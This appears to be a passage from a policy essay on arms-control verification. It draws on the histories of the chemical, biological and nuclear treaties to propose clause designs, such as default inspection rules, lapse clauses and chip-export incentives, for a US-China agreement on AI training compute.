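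Negotiators may not know which kind of state they are facing. The first kind also prefers a bare ban, which gives it 10 instead of 8, so it has a reason to pretend that inspections are unacceptable. *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen, 2009) describes this kind of bluff as a common cause of failed bargaining. The other governments can call the bluff only if they are willing to go without a treaty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) recounts that in the chemical weapons talks, Western governments treated compulsory on-site inspections as a condition for any comprehensive ban. They waited until 1987 for the Soviet Union to agree.

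The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a real example of a choice like the first state's. Its members put off creating a procedure for dealing with violations until they had agreed on most of their commitments. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, argues that this severely weakened the procedure, because governments that feared strong enforcement would consent only to a soft version. Some also defeated attempts to let it impose sanctions, which they feared others would use against them. Russia, which openly broke the rules, changed its behaviour mainly in response to compensation and threats of trade sanctions from outside the procedure. The case is about enforcement, not verification, and the same governments might have refused a strong procedure in 1987 too. But it is good evidence that states bargain differently once they have the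 main agreement.

The lock-in may end, because these values can change. If a scandal raised the value of verification to the first state from 3 to 6, accepting inspections would leave it better off by 1. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme probably led many governments to value verification more. Improved managed access could produce the same gain by reducing the burden of inspections from 5 to 2.

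Other states could also offer the reluctant one something else that it values at more than 2. Urpelainen discusses this method, called issue linkage, in which a state gives way on one subject in return for a gain on another. Linkage restores the package that negotiators broke up when they signed the ban alone. The United States used it when it made ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty depend on better verification, and when it tied airlines' access to its market to their governments' safety supervision. Urpelainen shows that linkage cannot leave either state worse off when only two are bargaining. With many states, that protection is certain only in some circumstances, such as when a unanimity rule gives each state a veto.

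Delay can also make verification harder to add. Urpelainen studied American and European efforts to harmonise their rules on testing chemicals. The two sides agreed to accept each other's test data, but failed to do the same for the notices that companies file before making or selling a chemical, because incompatible national rules on notices had become too costly to change. Something similar could happen with inspections if companies and armies build their operations on the assumption that no foreigner will ever visit.

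### Vetoes, secret programmes, industry and complacency

The consensus rule let the United States stop the biological weapons protocol almost alone, and it still lets a few governments hold up the present working group. But the chemical weapons negotiators also needed consensus, and they created an inspectorate. In the threshold test ban talks, both governments had an absolute veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar arrangement under START I, where a joint commission could act only if both sides agreed. Inspectors were still present around the clock at certain missile sites, because the treaty had already given them that right. A veto does the most harm when a state can use it to prevent verification from being created.

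Getting around a state's veto does not make that state join the treaty. Wan and colleagues praise the negotiators of the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter smaller ones, for allowing votes and setting a two-year deadline. The treaty gained 111 signatures, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The protocol on prison visits had the same result. After 2001, supporters of biological inspections could have signed a protocol among themselves, so the consensus rule cannot be the only reason they did not.

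Cheating may explain some refusals of inspections, but not all. The Soviet Union had an enormous biological weapons programme to hide, and South Africa, Libya and Iraq accepted wider nuclear inspections only after giving up their weapons programmes. But in 1987, while still running its biological programme, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to chemical weapons inspections anywhere on its territory. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s, after it had suspended its banned programmes. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol three decades after renouncing the weapons, partly to protect its defensive research. A state that is complying may therefore refuse inspections for much the same reason as one that is cheating, so a refusal is poor evidence of cheating.

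Companies have probably done more to shape inspection rules than to decide whether there would be any, though industry opposition seems at first to explain why the chemical weapons treaty has verification and the biological weapons treaty does not. Vaynman and Volpe argue that chemical companies had few secrets worth stealing, since their technology was mature and widespread, and were used to heavy regulation at home. Biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries and strongly opposed inspections. But Rosenberg found that by mid-2001 the American trade associations were taking no public position on the biological weapons protocol, and the trial visits suggested that companies could protect their secrets. The industrial countries that feared nuclear inspections in 1970 accepted them after negotiating limits on the inspectors.

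The modern biotechnology industry also cannot explain the original omission, because it barely existed in 1972. The techniques that made genetic engineering practical date to 1973, according to Vaynman and Volpe. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982, and by 2000 there were more than 125. The negotiators who returned to verification in the 1990s therefore faced an industry with far more to protect than in 1972.

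Finally, governments may stop pressing for verification because they think a ban has solved the problem. This fits the early years of the biological convention, when Britain and the United States felt safe enough to cut their defences. It also fits nuclear safeguards before 1991, when inspectors regularly confirmed Iraq's accounts. But complacency cannot explain the failure in 2001. By then Russia had admitted to the Soviet programme, and governments had spent ten years discussing how to detect another.

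### Does the technology decide?

The difficulty of inspecting a technology safely may explain both why negotiators leave verification out of a treaty and why their successors fail to add it. Two such treaties could then both remain without verification even if postponing it had no effect.

Vaynman and Volpe provide the best evidence for this view. They classified 24 weapons technologies by distinguishability and integration, the two variables that Daley applies to AI. Their theory predicts the worst prospects for technologies both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish, but it has few uses and is separate from most other activity, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the host's army. This would explain why states accepted nuclear inspections and rejected biological ones.

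The theory explains chemical weapons less well. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and modern biological technology the same ratings. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is little integrated into military forces but highly integrated into the civilian economy. Yet the chemical treaty has an inspectorate and the biological treaty has none. They attribute the difference to whether military or commercial concerns mattered more in each case. That is plausible, but nobody in 1972 could have predicted from the ratings alone which treaty would get inspectors. Chemical technology also changed little in the months before the Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1987, while Soviet politics had changed a great deal.

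Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that technology cannot fully explain why the Biological Weapons Convention exists. They think the United States might never have accepted a treaty with such weak checks if it had understood how much Moscow wanted the weapons, and that no treaty might have been better.

Deferral could also be a symptom of the politics surrounding a treaty. Koremenos finds that agreements are especially likely to include monitoring when governments are very uncertain how the others will behave. The biological convention fits this pattern, because Washington was too confident that nobody would bother to cheat. Koremenos (2014) adds that negotiators sometimes leave out important provisions on purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify punishments, for example, while the coffee agreements of the 1960s set them out in detail. She explains that states may rely on informal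 punishment instead. A gap in a treaty's text therefore does not prove that its members have put off a decision.

Vaynman attributes some heavily monitored agreements to political upheaval in a rival state. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Three months later, the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which included inspections. Upheaval helps explain the Soviet concessions on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, but post-Soviet Russia was at least as unsettled, and its agreement to exchange visits to biological sites soon broke down.

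Technology probably determines how burdensome an inspection is and how much cheating it can detect, while politics determines whether a government will accept that burden. Deferring verification can still matter if a state would have accepted a treaty that included inspections but will not accept inspections alone. Deferral is also risky when the technology is spreading, as biotechnology was after 1972 and AI is now, because verification may be possible when the treaty is signed but no longer possible when negotiators return to it. Daley points out that AI models can gain abilities by doing more computation after training. An inspection system that suited the first treaty might therefore miss much of what later negotiators cared about.

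### What a handful of cases cannot settle

The table has eight cases and at least six possible causes, several of which tend to occur together. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only case that combines technology whose peaceful and military uses are hard to distinguish, a consensus rule, no existing verification body and no duty to negotiate verification. Its failure to gain verification cannot show which of these four factors mattered most, or whether all of them were necessary.

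The cases also influenced one another. According to Wasil and colleagues, the founders of the chemical weapons inspectorate modelled it on the IAEA. The end of the Cold War affected several negotiations at once. Two of the eight rows come from the same nuclear treaty. The aviation and torture conventions are not about weapons, so their members risked less by admitting outsiders.

Famous treaties are also a biased sample because they exclude negotiations that collapsed before anyone signed, some of which may have failed because a government insisted on inspections. Looking only at whether countries obey their treaties would introduce another bias. Victor points out that compliance with environmental agreements is high largely because they require so little. When European countries promised in 1985 to cut sulphur pollution by 30%, several had already met the target or were about to. An undemanding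 treaty can work well without verification, but that doesn't show that a treaty requiring states to give up something they want would too.

Larger studies do not yet answer the question. In Koremenos's random sample, 60% of all agreements and 89% of disarmament agreements call for monitoring, while Wan and colleagues find no oversight in nearly 40% of arms control agreements. The studies use different sets of agreements and classify them differently, and neither result measures how often members add verification after signing.

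A proper test would begin with every arms control treaty that left verification out, about 50 if Wan and colleagues' count is right. Researchers would follow each one year by year and record every attempt to add inspections, including failed ones. They would rate the technology before learning the outcome, so that hindsight could not affect the rating, and search government archives for what each state would have accepted at the start. They would also need to include negotiations that ended without a treaty.

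The most useful comparisons would involve treaties that negotiators rushed for reasons unrelated to verification, such as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which officials hurried to finish for a summit. If rushed treaties gained verification less often than unhurried ones on similar technologies, deferral would look more like a cause of the failure to add verification than a symptom of other obstacles. But even with 50 treaties, researchers would struggle to separate half a dozen causes if only ten had ever gained verification.

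## Design choices that keep later verification possible

A state that already has the ban it wanted has little reason to accept inspections. If negotiators sign an AI agreement before the monitoring is ready, they need clauses that preserve a reason to accept inspections or create a new one. Older treaties contain several such clauses, and AI governance researchers have adapted some of them. A government that wants to stall can also exploit each of these clauses.

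### A deadline with a default

An AI agreement could require its parties to start negotiating data centre inspections within 60 days of signature and to finish within 18 months. This would follow Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which set a deadline but no penalty for missing it. A government can also attend every negotiating session and still let the deadline pass.

Default inspection rules would give the deadline more force. The negotiators would attach a short set of these rules to the treaty at signature, and they would take effect on the deadline unless the parties had agreed on better ones. A state that dislikes inspections could no longer avoid them by dragging out the talks. But both sides would have to accept the default rules when they sign, which would bring back part of the negotiation they wanted to postpone.

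The default would therefore have to be crude, and visits to count chips are a plausible choice because inspectors have long experience of counting. Scher and colleagues also note that anyone who walks into a large data centre would recognise it immediately.

### Limits that lapse, and limits that wait

Negotiators can also make the ban depend on verification. Under a lapse clause, a limit on training might end after three years unless inspections had begun. The first state in the lock-in example would lose 2 by adding inspections to a ban it already had. But if the ban would otherwise end, that state gets 8 by accepting inspections and nothing by refusing them, so it accepts.

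But the parties may not carry out the threat to let the ban expire. If they all prefer an unverified ban to no ban, they will want to extend it when the deadline comes. The clause works only if at least one important party would rather have no ban than an unverified one, perhaps because it suspects the others of cheating.

START I and its successor New START had expiry dates, but both treaties already had inspectors working under them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year limit on training computation, which the parties could extend by two years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. Finke also warns that with any fixed date, companies that expect the limit to end can prepare to expand as soon as it does, and everyone knows when to lobby.

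An expiry date could also destroy a norm that was useful without inspections. If the Biological Weapons Convention had been set to expire after five years, it would have ended in 1980, just as the United States was asking about the anthrax in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union could then have made biological weapons legally, and governments would have had no treaty to build on in the 1990s. To avoid this, governments could let only some obligations lapse. For example, they could keep a permanent promise that humans will control nuclear weapons, and attach the expiry date to a numerical limit on training, which would need revision within a few years anyway.

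Alternatively, the limit could stay suspended until verification is ready. The threshold test ban worked roughly this way. It took legal effect only when its inspection protocol did, though both governments observed the limit in the meantime. The risk is a long delay. The full test ban is still not in force after 30 years because states have not met its conditions. During a similar delay in an AI treaty, companies would also keep training larger models.

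### Work that starts at signature

A technical body could begin work as soon as governments sign, as the chemical weapons commission did within a month. The new body's staff would test equipment, write inspection manuals and train inspectors before the rules were final. Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because joint institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing what they share. Two governments could therefore set up a joint verification laboratory without waiting for new methods.

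IFP wants the United States to build much of the equipment anyway. Its proposals include a consortium of government and industry, hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. China would probably not trust equipment it had no part in designing, which is a reason to let a joint body help choose the designs.

That body would need partners with authority in both capitals, or the engineers might agree on a method that no ministry felt obliged to adopt. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has put one institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI. An American process that began with an executive order in June 2026 is voluntary and incomplete. In China, at least nine bodies have a stake, including the armed forces and the security ministries.

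The technical body could also run joint experiments before anyone settles the rules, as American and Soviet scientists did at their nuclear test sites in 1988. An American team might attach recorders to a Chinese test cluster, estimate the size of a training run, and look for a second run the hosts had tried to hide. The teams would then swap roles.

The governments should agree beforehand on how accurate verification must be. Otherwise a government that dislikes the result can demand more accuracy, much as the Reagan administration did with seismology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that most verification methods are immature, but argues that several imperfect ones could be effective together. The accuracy requirement should therefore apply to the combination of methods, not to each one.

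Early technical work can become a substitute for commitment. Experts from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS, the university's security centre. They have published reports on terminology, which a treaty would need, but the talks bind neither government. Deadlines help prevent this, especially if the technical body must give the governments a finished proposal by a set date. Technical work can still be valuable without commitment, as with the monitoring network for the full nuclear test ban.

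Declarations and a right to ask questions can start on the first day too. Each government would list its large data centres and announce big training runs, and the other could ask about anything that looked odd. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a government to acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

Nobody would check the answers at first, as with declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, but inspectors could later compare the answers with what they found, as they did in Syria. The MIRI draft also protects people who report violations and offers them asylum. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, so this protection could be one of the more effective early clauses, though governments may dislike it for the same reason.

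### Numbers that will need to change

Researchers disagree on how large a training run a treaty should ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Researchers also disagree on whether thresholds should rise or fall over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold to 10²⁶. More efficient training, however, is a reason to lower thresholds.

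Whichever threshold negotiators choose will soon be out of date, so they should keep it out of the main text. They could put it in a technical annex that a qualified majority, such as two-thirds of the members, can change for everyone. The annex could also contain the inspection methods and the list of chips the treaty covers. The precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules of chemicals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead proposes that national AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold, which might be faster but would leave a politically sensitive decision to officials.

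Majority voting may keep the strongest states out, since they have the most to lose from a vote that goes against them. Negotiators can reassure them by limiting what a majority may decide. States would accept the inspectors' right of entry when they joined, and later votes could change only the details. But it is not always clear whether a change is a detail or a new obligation. For example, lowering a limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ changes only one digit but could bring many more laboratories under inspection.

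The vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft avoid the problem, but they also let either Washington or Beijing keep an outdated limit in place. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two governments, so an agreement between them would need another default. The annex could halve the limit every year unless both governments voted to stop it. A limit of 10²⁵ would then fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years. That decline is slower than either estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient.

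### Framework conventions and optional protocols

Some treaties deliberately leave their details for later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes framework conventions as a two-step process in which states first accept loosely specified obligations and then fill them in with protocols. For AI, it recommends a hybrid that has a wide scope and sets specific duties from the start wherever states already agree. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues) also proposes a convention with supporting protocols.

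The usual model for a framework convention is the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone, which committed its members to research but set no binding limits on emissions. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. Because states had not yet obtained those limits, they could still use them as a bargaining chip. The Biological Weapons Convention gave its members the ban first, which left only inspections to negotiate, and some members did not want them. A framework convention on AI is therefore safer if it postpones the limits along with verification, so that a state must accept both to get either.

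This approach leaves a period with no limits at all. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that and would impose limits immediately, leaving only the conditions for relaxing them until later. The expiry date then becomes more important, because it keeps the limits open to negotiation.

A framework can also remain without much effect. The Council of Europe lists 21 signatories to its AI convention, including all the G7 members, but only one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force, by the European Union in May 2026. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, praises the convention's flexibility but expects its exemptions for most private companies to limit its effect.

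An optional protocol would let willing states accept inspections, as the 1997 nuclear protocol and the one on prison visits did, but the most suspect states could stay out. With AI, inspectors might still reach some of the computing work of states that stay out, because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in third countries, according to IFP. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

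If the countries that host such data centres accepted a protocol, inspectors could check foreign companies' work there without permission from Washington or Beijing. The companies could respond by moving sensitive work home. That would be harder for Chinese companies, which use foreign data centres partly because American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

### Chips and markets as an incentive

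Access to chips or markets could persuade a state to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse, much as access to the American market encouraged governments to supervise their airlines. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a plan in which an international organisation would certify states, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

The United States can also offer AI chips. IFP estimates that export controls give the country about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and wants to tighten them partly to gain leverage in negotiations. But that leverage helps in treaty talks only if Washington is willing to relax the controls in exchange for access.

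NIPP (2026), an American think tank, accuses China of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing them. If China did the same here, the United States would deliver the chips but its inspectors would not get in. The United States could reduce the risk by delivering the chips in small batches, each after a completed inspection. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks as a stronger safeguard for future chips. These would stop a chip from working unless several governments kept renewing its licence.

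Even then, chips are an awkward reward, because every delivery adds to the computing power that inspectors have to monitor. They also give the United States no reason to admit Chinese inspectors, so Beijing would have to offer something else in exchange for that access.

### Why not insist on everything at the start?

A government could reject all these clauses as too fragile and demand complete verification at signature. That would avoid the lock-in but might also prevent a treaty. Before the September summit, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both leaders seemed uninterested in slowing down, and a demand for intrusive inspections was unlikely to make the idea more attractive. Sheehan (2026) argues for a more modest course, "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

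Postponing the checks also carries a risk that grows with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country could advance if it secretly resumed training. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it resumed at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumed after two years. The leader would then have less time to respond, so deterring secret training would take more monitoring.

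In the model, the pause can hold as long as the necessary monitoring costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. With Gan's numbers, that is 18.9 months. If the two countries also do matching safety research and can verify it, the pause can hold for 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes cooperation impossible from the start.

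The exact months mean little, because Gan assumed many of the inputs and the model includes the cost of running the monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring would expose. The model still gives a good reason to set an early date for the first inspections and to fund cheaper monitoring before then.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises a broader objection to plans for an American-Chinese pause. Monitoring may reveal whether a state is breaking an agreement, but it cannot give the state a reason to stay as technology, leaders and relative power change. This is true whether verification is built in from the start or added later.

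A withdrawal clause can at least slow a departure. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which the departing state would give up or disable its large chip clusters. A government that had decided to leave might well ignore that obligation.

### An illustration: declaring large training runs

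Suppose the United States and China agree to tell each other about every company or state training run above 10²⁵ operations, without limiting the size of the runs. They sign before anyone can reliably check what a data centre is computing. They apply the agreement provisionally from the day of signature, because the US Senate could take years to consider it. No government has proposed this agreement, and its terms are invented to show how the clauses fit together.

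| Date | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Signature | Each side lists its data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips, announces large runs 30 days ahead, and answers questions within five days. A joint technical body opens within a month. An annex contains default inspection rules, which allow four visits a year to each country to count chips and examine cables. |
| Month 6 | The technical body completes one joint experiment in each country. The visiting team must estimate the size of a training run to within a factor of two. |
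| Month 18 | Inspections begin under rules that the governments have agreed or, failing that, under the default rules. After each completed visit to China, the United States releases a batch of chip export licences. |
| Month 36 | Inspectors begin re-running samples of the work to check the records. If either side refuses, the duty to announce runs ends six months later. The lists, questions and visits continue. |

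In month 4, China announces a 30-day run on 12,000 H100s. At the chip speed in MIRI's calculation, that is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The chips need about 8 megawatts of electricity, but American satellite images suggest that the site has power lines for 35 megawatts, enough for 50,000 chips. The United States asks about the difference, and China answers that the other chips serve customers. At this stage, the Americans can only record the answer. From month 18, inspectors can count the chips and see how the cables connect them. From month 36, they can test the records of what the chips did.

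China might stall at signature by leaving several data centres off its list. The United States could then hold back its own announcements until the list was complete. Neither side would have lost much, but China would also have faced little penalty for stalling, so the agreement could fail at the outset.

If China refused to host its experiment at month 6, the technical body would still hold the American one and report the refusal, and the date for inspections would not change. However, nobody would have tested the equipment in a Chinese data centre, and Beijing could later say with some justification that it did not trust the results.

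The side that stalls at month 18 might be the United States, because American companies do not want Chinese inspectors near their chips. The default rules would take effect regardless. If the United States then turned inspectors away, it would be in open breach, and China could suspend its own visits and announcements, whereas in 2001 the United States could reject the biological weapons protocol without breaking any obligation. The default rules still would not make the United States admit the inspectors, and the chip licences would give it no incentive to do so, since they reward only China.

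Either side could stall at month 36. China, for example, might say that re-running samples would expose military secrets. The duty to announce runs would then end in six months, which would hurt whichever side valued the announcements more. If that was the United States, it would be tempted to extend the duty without the new checks. The treaty could not prevent this, because its only two parties can always agree to change it. Both governments would still have 18 months of inspection reports, and inspectors could go on counting chips.
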